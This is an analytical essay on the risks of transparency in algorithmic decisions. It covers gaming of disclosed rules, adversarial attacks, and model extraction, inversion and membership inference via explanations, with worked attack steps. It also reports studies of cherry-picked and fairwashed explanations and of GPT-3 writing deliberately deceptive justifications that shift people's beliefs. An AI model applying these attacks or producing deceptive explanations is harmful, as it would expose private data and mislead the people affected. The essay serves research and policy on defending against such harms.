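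*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) analyses announcements of this kind. For example, a firm tells job applicants that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which, so applicants who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. In a test on artificial data designed to show the effect, publishing a single rule gave 88.4% accuracy, while announcing three possible rules and using one of them gave 99.2%. In another test, the burden on qualified people first fell and then rose as the number of possible rules grew. The analysis assumes that people prepare for the worst case, but an applicant who is willing to gamble may study only one topic.

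### How often is gaming a serious threat?

The loan example makes gaming easy by assumption. Two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that it is usually harder, and that decision-makers invoke it too readily. In their view, a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
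2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change enough to affect the decision.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

Many disclosures fail at least one of these conditions. Applicants can't change their age or the data a bank used to train its model. If a model combines many inputs in a complicated way, applicants may not know which changes would help. And if a good borrower uses the published rule to overcome a mistaken refusal, the decision becomes more accurate.

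Cofone and Strandburg also argue that accurate measures are usually hard to game. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires only ten hours of volunteering, many people who lack that devotion will qualify. If it requires ten hours a week for five years, hardly anyone will do that just to get the job, which makes the requirement both more accurate and harder to game.

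They admit exceptions. If the police know where a gang meets, going there is an excellent sign of membership, but the gang can move once it learns that they know. The same problem could affect a bank's lending model. Its accuracy on past applicants, who didn't know the rule, doesn't show how accurate it will be once applicants know it. The bank needs to know why each input predicts repayment and how easily people could fake it.

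Decision-makers may also want secrecy for other reasons, such as hiding bias or careless design, and they often cite trade secrets too. Cofone and Strandburg suggest comparing the claim about gaming with the system's errors. Gaming leads to undeserved approvals, so if a bank already tolerates many of those, its sudden worry about gaming is suspicious. They want decision-makers to justify such claims and, even when the claims are sound, to publish the parts of the system that people can't game.

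However, they concede that a secret rule is sometimes best for society, because designing one that is accurate, fair and hard to game would be too difficult or expensive. That seems right for selecting tax returns for audit, where people could use a published threshold to work out how much they could safely hide. The argument is much less convincing as a reason for a bank not to show a loan applicant the income figure it has on file for him.

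### Does it help attackers to know that a model has a defence?

Some people go further than gaming a rule and try to make a model malfunction. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a model might label a slightly altered picture of a dog as a cat. Attackers often can't access the model they want to fool, so they develop the altered picture on their own substitute model and hope it fools the target too.

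Developers can train a model to resist such changes. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether it helps attackers to know that a developer has done this. They ran nine attacks against image classifiers, using 181 models in all. On average, attacks worked better when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended.

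The researchers turned these results into a game. The company chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a substitute. For one attack, called VNI-FGSM, on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, the company's model got the following shares of images wrong:

| | Company's model is undefended | Company's model is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's substitute is undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
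| Attacker's substitute is defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the Nash version of the game, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. If the company always used a defended model, the attacker would use a defended substitute and cause 36.41% errors. The company does slightly better by being unpredictable. If it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can expect 36.07% errors with either substitute. (An undefended model is worth using occasionally because it is more accurate on ordinary images, with 24.22% errors instead of 28.34%.)

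In the Stackelberg version, the company moves first and the attacker sees which kind of model it has chosen. The company can no longer benefit from being unpredictable, so it chooses the defended model, the attacker matches that choice, and the error rate is 36.41%. Transparency therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points compared with the other version.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for every attack on two collections of images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Transparency made the company worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, transparency made the company 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

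The paper concludes that transparency can be at odds with security. Its experiment does show this, but the effect is small, and it arises because the Stackelberg version restricts the company to announcing and committing to one kind of model. If the company instead published its whole policy, including the figure of 21.53%, but secretly chose the model at random for each image, the attacker could still expect only 36.07% errors, the same as in the Nash version. Publishing the policy would not help the attacker as long as nobody could predict the individual choices.

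The study covers only image classifiers and a single fact about them, so a chatbot's developer can't use it to judge how much it would be safe to reveal about the chatbot's filters. Knowing in detail what a filter detects would presumably help attackers much more than knowing only that it exists.

### Staying safe when the design is known

Security engineers have long tried to build systems that stay safe even if attackers know how they work. In cryptography this is called Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for military ciphers in 1883. Only the cipher's key has to stay secret. The key is short, and its owner can replace it if it leaks. An open design also lets outsiders find faults before attackers do.

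The published cutoff of 12 meets this standard because it works even though every applicant knows it. The company with the randomly chosen model comes close, and its individual choices serve as the key.

The weights of most learned models are not like a cryptographic key, because a developer can't cheaply replace them with others that an attacker would have to study from scratch. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage, and Fenaux and colleagues note that attacks become more effective the more the attacker knows. Companies therefore keep their weights secret and limit how often people can query their models. A developer that releases open weights gives up both protections.

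Randomised smoothing and formal verification come closer to the principle because they can guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size will alter a model's answer, whatever the attacker knows. But Fenaux and colleagues say these methods often need too much computation to be practical. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes. The defences that developers normally use need less computation but offer no guarantee.

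Keeping the weights secret doesn't make a model safe either, because attackers can develop their attacks on a substitute model. Researchers had underestimated this danger because they tested attacks only with undefended substitutes. Against defended models on CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended substitute raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points.

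So developers have good reason to keep weights and the details of filters private for now, but they should test their models as if attackers knew about the defences. They can then publish the results to show users how well the protection works without explaining how to defeat it.

### When true information makes everyone worse off

Openness can also do harm when nobody is cheating or attacking anything. Weller illustrates this with an example of Braess's paradox, taken from work by Frank Kelly. Six cars have to get from a town S to a town T, through either U or V. The time each road takes depends on the number of cars on it, x:

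| Road | Time |
|---|---|
| S to U | 10x |
| U to T | x + 50 |
| S to V | x + 50 |
| V to T | 10x |
| U to V (unknown to drivers) | x + 10 |

At first, three cars take each route, and every trip takes 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83 minutes, assuming the units are minutes. Then everyone learns about the road from U to V. A driver on the route through U can turn off towards V and arrive in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes. This slows the last stretch for the drivers who came through V, whose trip now takes 93 minutes. One of them can cut that to 92 by also going through U and taking the road to V.

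Traffic then settles with two cars on each of the three routes. Four cars use the road from S to U and four use the road from V to T, so every trip takes 92 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes, and every trip takes nine minutes longer than it did before the drivers learned about the road from U to V.

In a variant of the example, everyone knows about the road, but half the time road works add 30 minutes to it. If drivers don't know whether there are road works that day, they all avoid the road and take 83 minutes. If they do know, they take 83 minutes on days with road works and 92 on other days, an average of 87.5. Weller adds that, with slightly different travel times, telling only a few drivers about the road could make everyone faster, though those few would gain the most. A navigation app company could use this to justify giving some customers better routes.

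The information in these examples is accurate, and each driver uses it sensibly. The harm arises because many drivers act on the same information and slow each other down. Navigation apps can create the same conditions, and so can any AI system that ranks people for a fixed number of places. If a bank could make only 100 loans and published its scoring rule, every serious applicant might pay to gain two points. The same 100 people would then get the loans, and all of the applicants would have spent money without improving their chances.

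The example doesn't apply to information that people can use without making things worse for others. If the pregnant patient learns that a chatbot is unreliable about headaches and calls her midwife, other patients' answers don't get worse. If the rejected applicant finds somebody else's debts in his file, correcting the mistake helps him and gives the bank a more accurate record. Even on the roads, a high enough toll between U and V would bring the trip back to 83 minutes with every driver fully informed.

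## What do explanations reveal about training data and the model itself?

A bank's explanations can reveal more than the bank intended, even to someone who isn't trying to game its rule. The bank computes each explanation from a model trained on other people's records, so the explanation contains some information about both the model and the records. Researchers have studied three kinds of attack that use this information.

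| Attack | What the attacker gets | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | The model's owner |
| Model inversion | Private details from someone's record | Usually the person who received the explanation |
| Membership inference | Whether someone's record was in the training data | People in the training data |

### Copying the model

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. One common explanation is the gradient, which measures how the score changes with a small change in each input. For this model, the gradient is w for every applicant.

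Suppose the inputs are income in tens of thousands of pounds and years of credit history. An applicant with £30,000 and four years gets a score of 0.60, and the explanation tells him that each extra £10,000 adds 0.10 and each extra year adds 0.05. He can then calculate the constant, 0.60 − 3 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.10, which gives him the whole model. Without the explanation, he would need scores from three applications, because the model has three unknown numbers. In general, the number of plain scores needed is one more than the number of inputs, so for a model with 500 inputs, one explained score replaces 501 plain ones.

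Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for small neural networks of the form

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

The sum runs over h hidden units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises steadily on the other, so between boundaries the whole network behaves like a linear model. An attacker can use this to recover the network:

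1. The attacker picks a random line through the space of possible inputs and asks for gradients at points along it.
2. Where two points have different gradients, a boundary lies between them. The attacker keeps halving the gap until it almost certainly contains only one boundary.
3. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives the weights of the unit that switched on or off there, except for their sign.
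4. After finding all h units, the attacker uses 2h plain answers to work out the signs.

This takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. With plain answers, it takes on the order of d × h queries for d inputs. The difference makes sense because the network has roughly d × h weights, and each gradient supplies d numbers while a plain answer supplies one. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

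For larger networks, Milli and colleagues had no proof, so they trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two bigger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the picture, which developers do to make explanations look cleaner, gave practically no protection against copying.

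Counterfactual explanations help people copy a model in another way, because each one is a point just across the model's decision boundary. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, by Aïvodji and colleagues, a copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census dataset after 1,000 queries. In another, Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly.

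Anyone who can query a model freely can copy it to some extent, as with distillation from chatbots' reasoning, so explanations mostly make copying easier. Copying takes a commercial advantage from the owner and may also harm applicants and people in the training data. Someone with a copy can test ways to manipulate the bank's decisions, or attack the training data, without querying the bank again. A bank that publishes a readable points card has already disclosed its model, so it no longer has to prevent theft, but it still has to prepare for applicants who try to manipulate their scores.

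### Working out someone's details

The rejected applicant might post his explanation on a forum to ask for advice, blacking out his income but leaving its Shapley value, +0.20. If the model is linear and its inputs are independent, that value is the weight for income times how far his income is above the average.

A stranger on the forum applied to the same bank twice. The share for income was −0.10 with an income of £20,000 and +0.10 with £40,000. The weight is therefore 0.10 per £10,000, and the average income is £30,000. This shows that the man earns £50,000, even though the figure was blacked out.

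Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that such a reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. More complicated models allow only estimates, but these can be accurate enough to matter. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They found that the inputs with the most influence on the model, which are also the ones an applicant most needs to hear about, were the easiest to reconstruct.

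Explanations can reveal attributes that the model never received as inputs. Duddu and Boutet removed attributes such as race and sex from the model's inputs and could still infer them from its explanations, because other inputs were correlated with them.

None of this requires the applicant's record to be in the training data, so protecting that data doesn't protect him. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating the explanation itself as sensitive, with limits on who can read it and how long the bank keeps it. The bank could also warn him not to post it.

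### Was this person in the training data?

The attacker in these studies already has a person's record and wants to know only whether the developer trained on it. For some datasets, the answer reveals private information. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a colleague's record was in the training data learns the colleague's diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, carried out the first extensive study of how explanations help with this. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. Near those examples, small changes to the input hardly affect the output, so the gradient is small and its entries vary little. The attack therefore guesses that x was in the training data if

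Var(φ(x)) ≤ τ

where φ(x) is the explanation, Var measures how much its entries differ from one another, and τ is a threshold. The attacker can set τ by training a similar model on similar data.

The attack did better than guessing on shopping histories with 600 inputs and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The models trained on these datasets had partly memorised them. The hospital model was right 98% of the time on records it had trained on and 52% on new ones. On census records, where the model was 85% accurate on both training and new records, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on photographs, because the model's gradients vary too much from one picture to the next.

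Attacks using LIME had done no better than guessing, but Shokri and colleagues' conjecture that explanations of this type were not vulnerable now looks wrong. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a record lies from the boundary of the simple model that LIME fits around it. On the same kind of shopping data, this identified members of the training set with 85% accuracy. Using the distance between a record and its counterfactual instead, accuracy reached 95%. An earlier method that relied on the model's answers alone needed about 2,500 queries per person to estimate a similar distance, while this attack needs one.

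The attack requires about 30 records whose membership the attacker already knows. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the model. On census data with 14 inputs, the counterfactual attacks were right 49 to 51% of the time. Even on the shopping data, LIME distances for members and non-members were nearly the same when the model generalised well. A lending model with a few dozen inputs and many training records may therefore leak little about membership, although it may be easy to copy.

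High accuracy in a balanced test can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose an attack is 95% accurate for members and non-members alike, but only one in 100 of the people an attacker checks was in the data. The attack will wrongly flag about five people for every member it finds, so only 16% of the people it flags will be members.

### How much do explanations add?

Models leak through their ordinary answers too, so the fair question is how much worse an explanation makes things. Oksuz and colleagues write this as

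Δ = M(output and explanation) − M(output alone)

where M is the attack's success, and the attacker has the same background knowledge and the same number of queries in both cases.

Few of the 25 studies isolate this difference. One that comes close trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, and found that explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on two simple image sets and by 7 to 9 on two harder ones. In a study of brain recordings, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%. But Shokri and colleagues found that combining explanations with the model's other outputs worked no better than the most revealing source alone. An explanation probably helps an attacker most when a service otherwise returns only a yes or no.

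Oksuz and colleagues found no single ranking of explanations by danger. Raw gradients are especially useful for copying a model, and counterfactuals for locating its decision boundary. Heat maps over a picture help to reconstruct the picture because they preserve its layout. The danger depends on whether the explanation contains the particular quantity an attack needs, which is also why LIME could look safe in 2019 and leaky in 2026.

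The studies are hard to compare. They measure different things, such as how often a copy agrees with the original model or how closely a reconstructed image resembles the real one. They call an attack "black-box" whether the attacker sees only a label or a full gradient. Even "one query" is ambiguous, since a single LIME explanation can require running the model thousands of times. New attacks also tend to change several things at once. Liu and colleagues reported a strong attack guided by explanations, but it kept much of its advantage over older attacks when they removed the explanations.

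*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on its set-up. It reports the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000, a standard at which guessing would catch 0.1%. With LIME explanations of a photograph classifier, the first attack caught 0.37%. When trained with non-members drawn from a different kind of data, the attack caught 10.26%. Some of that improvement may come from telling the two kinds of data apart rather than detecting membership.

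Nearly all of this evidence is about tabular data and images. Oksuz and colleagues found little on text or chatbots, so these studies don't show what a chatbot's explanation to the pregnant patient might reveal about other patients.

Withholding explanations doesn't remove the risk either. An attacker who can send enough queries can run LIME without the bank's help.

### Differential privacy

The attacks above work on some models and fail on others, and a developer can't test against attacks that nobody has invented. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all of them, at least for the people in the training data. Let A be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model with added noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

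P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

The value of ε limits how much more likely one person's record can make any result. With ε = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%, while with ε = 1, a result can become at most about 2.7 times as likely.

This limits membership inference directly, because the share of members an attack correctly flags can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members and ε is 1, it can catch no more than 0.27% of members. The protection also covers any explanation that the bank computes only from the finished model, since further calculation can't recover information that training has removed.

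To train a model this way, developers usually limit how much each example can change the weights at every step and then add random noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues did this with ε between 8 and 10, and their image classifiers lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance. The guarantee is weak at these settings. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so an attack could catch almost everyone without violating the guarantee. In their tests, however, the noise often protected members far better than the guarantee required. For one gradient method, the share of members caught fell from 10.38% to 0.19%.

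But for ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples, the share fell only from 14.90% to 13.84%. This is probably because such a method takes its examples from the stored data, and noise added during training does not protect records that the bank then shows to people.

Noise also changes the explanations. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of privately trained models were largely uncorrelated with those of ordinary models. That alone doesn't make them false, because the private model's decisions may actually depend on different factors. More worryingly, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues in which private training severely reduced the fidelity of explanations across many types of model and data.

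A bank could instead add noise to the explanation itself. Then an applicant who asks twice gets two different explanations, and an attacker who asks many times can average the noise away. The bank could avoid both problems by generating one noisy explanation per decision and storing it, but the applicant would still rely on numbers that are partly random.

Adding noise to counterfactual explanations also makes the changes they suggest less realistic. In one set of experiments in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025), a score for how unrealistic these changes were rose from 0.356 to 3.289 as the researchers added noise. Small amounts of noise reduced attackers' success at copying the model only slightly, and larger amounts had a clearer effect. More noise therefore protects the model's owner better, but it also makes an applicant more likely to be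 told to make an impossible change.

Accepting less privacy doesn't always restore the quality of explanations. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) found that, in models that combine many decision trees, the consistency of explanations depended on the number of trees and not on the privacy parameter ε. For text models, *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) identified some combinations of privacy method and explanation method that did reasonably well on both privacy and explanation quality, so the trade-off varies with the methods chosen.

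Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried less demanding measures that don't change the model, such as cutting off extreme values in an explanation, deleting weak ones and adding a little noise. These reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they aren't guaranteed to work against other attacks. The usefulness figure also calls for caution. The researchers measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that was identical for every applicant would get a perfect score.

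### One person's explanation, another person's record

The rejected applicant may want to know whether the bank treated people like him the same way. The most direct answer would be to show him similar cases and their outcomes, but those cases are other people's loan records.

Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. To measure influence, they retrained the model without each record in turn. If an attacker requests an explanation for someone's record and that same record appears in the list, the person was certainly in the training data. When each explanation listed five records, 63% of the patients in a hospital dataset and 21% of the people in a census dataset appeared in their own explanations.

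An attacker can also discover records they don't already have by choosing queries on which the records already found have no influence. This method recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs in a dataset of dogs and fish. It recovered under 5% of the hospital and census records, which have far fewer input features. Shokri and colleagues recovered significantly more of these by querying each record they had already found.

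Unusual people were often the most exposed. A model often has to memorise an unusual case because it can't learn much about it from others, and this gives the record a large influence on its own prediction. In the hospital data, all of the children aged ten or under appeared in their own explanations, though each experiment included only about four of them. Black people in the census data were one exception, as they were less exposed than average.

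Counterfactuals can expose people in less visible ways. Hamdache and colleagues describe a method, NICE, that starts from the record of a real person who got the other decision, then swaps that person's values into the applicant's record until the decision changes. The advice "you would have been approved with this income and this job" may therefore contain a stranger's income and job. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found that an attacker can infer whether a person's record was in the training data from a collection of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model.

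The bank could make the cases less specific, so that each matches at least two people. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this approach with counterfactuals. The approach usually protected sensitive details better, but many of the suggested changes no longer produced the promised decision. An applicant might follow such advice for a year and be refused again.

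This conflict begins when he wants to compare himself with other borrowers, not when he checks his own file, which involves no other borrowers.

Averages are safer to reveal than individual cases, but they work best for people who resemble many others. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant the average income of similar borrowers it approved, with incomes capped at £100,000 and enough noise added for differential privacy at ε = 1. If there are 100 such borrowers, one person can shift the average by at most £1,000, and the standard method adds noise of about that size. If there are five, one person can shift it by up to £20,000, so the noise has to be about £20,000, which makes the figure nearly useless.

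*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) reports the same effect for feature attributions, with more noise in the explanations given to minority groups. Shokri and colleagues point out that without the noise, members of those groups may be more likely to have their records revealed. A bank explaining a decision to an unusual applicant has to draw on the few customers who resemble him, and an observer could recognise those customers most easily.

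## Can a company use explanations to mislead?

The attacks on privacy work even when a bank's explanations are honest. But a bank may also benefit from misleading an applicant about why it refused him, because he is then less likely to complain. Whether this deception works depends partly on how closely people examine the reasons they get.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment on the effect of giving reasons. As each of 120 people at a New York university was about to use a copying machine, a stranger asked to go first. The stranger gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

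| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, as if people had noticed that there was a reason without considering what it was. It made no difference when the favour was large.

The study is much weaker than its fame suggests. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. A critique on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of that gap at 14 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. According to the critique, popular accounts leave out the large favours. With small and large requests combined, 37.5% of people agreed when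 given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes later copying-machine experiments that did not reproduce the result, though they were only partial replications and used different wording. In one, people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said they felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If that is right, an empty explanation is most likely to succeed when people have little at stake, such as when they read a note on why they are seeing an advertisement. It would probably not satisfy someone who has just been denied a mortgage.

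### Empty, false and selected explanations

If a bank tells a rejected applicant only that he did not meet its lending criteria, he can see that the explanation is empty. If the bank blames his income when the model refused him because of his postcode, the explanation is false, and the bank may face penalties if anyone finds out. It is safer for the bank to find several true explanations and give him the one that best suits the bank, because that explanation will prove correct if he tests it.

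*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example. Bob's model refuses Alice a loan, and Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. But the model would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but if Bob had given her the second one, she might have gone to a lawyer instead of working for two more years.

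Bob had said that he preferred explanations with as few changes as possible, so in this case he broke his own rule. He could have avoided that by choosing the rule afterwards. In another of the paper's examples, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and the bank finds five changes that would get her the loan. These are two of them:

| Change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
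| Earn €3,000 more and be a man | 2 | 1.04 |
| Earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older | 3 | 1.02 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of sex or type of job counts as 1, and changes in income and age count as fractions of the range among the candidates, which is €10,000 for income and five years for age. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04 for the explanation that changes her sex and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 for the one that changes her job. The bank has to reveal that her sex mattered if its rule is to report the fewest changes, but it can cite her job instead if its rule is to report the shortest distance. Both rules are standard, and she can't tell whether the bank chose one after seeing what each would reveal.

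A bank can also hide discrimination without intending to. Many people recommend that explanations name only things an applicant can change, but this leaves out sex and race. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) warns that such advice can be abused, and argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) discusses why a company might select explanations deliberately, for example to avoid blame or to put off applicants it doesn't want.

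### Can explanations serve the law when interests conflict?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this problem into a general argument against relying on methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, which explain an unreadable model's decisions after the fact. They accept that these methods help when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. A bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, and there the argument runs as follows:

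1. The law asks for explanations so that people can trust a system, contest its decisions or do better next time. An explanation can serve these purposes only if it is correct.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different, and there is no neutral way to say which of two reasonable methods is right.
3. The company can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest.
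4. An outsider can't show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

The evidence for the second and third steps is strong. Using a standard dataset that describes German credit applicants by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A company can also change the explanations by changing the model. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about that applicant.

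Choosing the comparison group gives a company even more control over the explanation. Suppose a bank's linear model adds 0.10 to a man's score and nothing to a woman's, and half of all applicants are men. If the bank compares a woman with all applicants, her sex gets a share of 0.10 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05. If it compares her only with other women, the share is 0.10 × (0 − 0) = 0. The model is the same in both cases, and the bank could defend either comparison.

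The argument is most convincing when an applicant wants to prove discrimination, because that is what the bank most wants to hide. It is weaker when the applicant only wants a different decision next time. Alice did get her loan by following Bob's advice, although it took her two years. The argument doesn't apply to a plain list of the figures the bank used, which is either right or wrong.

Researchers have also shown that companies could do more than select among true explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) demonstrated on real datasets that an explanation can make an unfair model look fair. Hinns and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and colleagues in which both LIME and SHAP gave innocent-looking explanations of biased models. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports that a misleading explanation can also make the model's later unfair decisions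 look fair, which suggests that it will be difficult to detect. These papers don't establish how often companies do this.

### Deceptive explanations from language models

A chatbot can easily write a new justification for every user. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how incorrect justifications affect people. 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Some verdicts were honest and others were deliberately wrong.

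| Effect of deceptive feedback on ratings | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the damage, but the reason added substantially to it. The researchers had filtered GPT-3's explanations for relevance and coherence, so unfiltered ones might have had less effect. Newer models would probably write better explanations.

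Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it may not mean that lies are inherently more convincing. If people already leaned towards the right answer, honest explanations could not change their ratings as much.

Most traits that might be expected to protect people did not. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict, but trust made no clear difference to how much further they were swayed when the verdict came with a reason. People who thought they knew a topic well were more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

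People were misled somewhat less when an explanation's logic was invalid. For example, "Because vaccine factories use energy" is true but doesn't support the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. "Because vaccine factories emit more than any other industry" would support it much better if it were true. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, there was no significant difference.

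So it may help to teach people to ask whether a reason supports its conclusion, as Danry and colleagues suggest. But this doesn't expose a false premise in a valid argument, and it would not have helped Alice, because Bob's explanation was both true and relevant. Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot recommends the pharmacy's own painkiller to the pregnant patient because it is safe in pregnancy. This may be true, but so may the same claim about a cheaper brand that the chatbot doesn't mention.

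### Fixing the method in advance

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to take away the company's choice of explanation before it knows what any explanation will reveal. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this while keeping the model secret. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's weights but prevents the bank from later claiming it used different ones. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a cryptographic proof that it computed the explanation correctly from those weights.

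LIME's variants are random, so a bank could run it repeatedly and keep the result it liked best. To prevent this, the variants depend on two random numbers, one that the bank commits to in advance and one that the customer supplies. For neural networks and standard LIME, each proof took at most a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check.

This prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. But the bank still chooses the model and settings, and it could privately try many combinations before committing to one. Simply announcing a method would leave the bank even more freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines how SHAP can give different explanations of the same case when someone reruns it.

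Hinns and colleagues show that it is hard to detect afterwards whether a provider has chosen explanations selectively, even for an auditor who has the code. Using census data, they simulated a provider that generated ten counterfactuals per person and avoided reporting any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the shortest distance, an auditor could detect the selection by checking ten cases. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, all ten cases appeared to follow the rule, because many counterfactuals tied. The auditor would have had to check 100 cases to find eight that broke it.

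One proposal is for regulators to agree on detailed rules for each sector, including how to rank explanations and which random settings to use. A bank could then no longer pick a convenient ranking for each customer. The outcome would still depend on which rules the regulators chose. For example, a rule to report only things that applicants can change would make it easy for a bank to hide discrimination based on traits they can't change.

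### Testing the explanations

Another reply is to compare explanations with what the model does. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of customers, who pool the decisions and explanations customers received and look for inconsistencies. The paper proves that this can take an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the model has many inputs, because each explanation covers only cases close to one customer's. With dozens of inputs, hardly any two customers may be similar enough for one's explanation to apply to the other's decision.

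People also have to agree on what they are testing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness disagree because they test different claims. For example, one test may check whether the model uses the factors in the explanation to compute its output, and another whether the score drops when those factors are removed. A company that doesn't say which claim it is making can cite whichever test its explanations pass.

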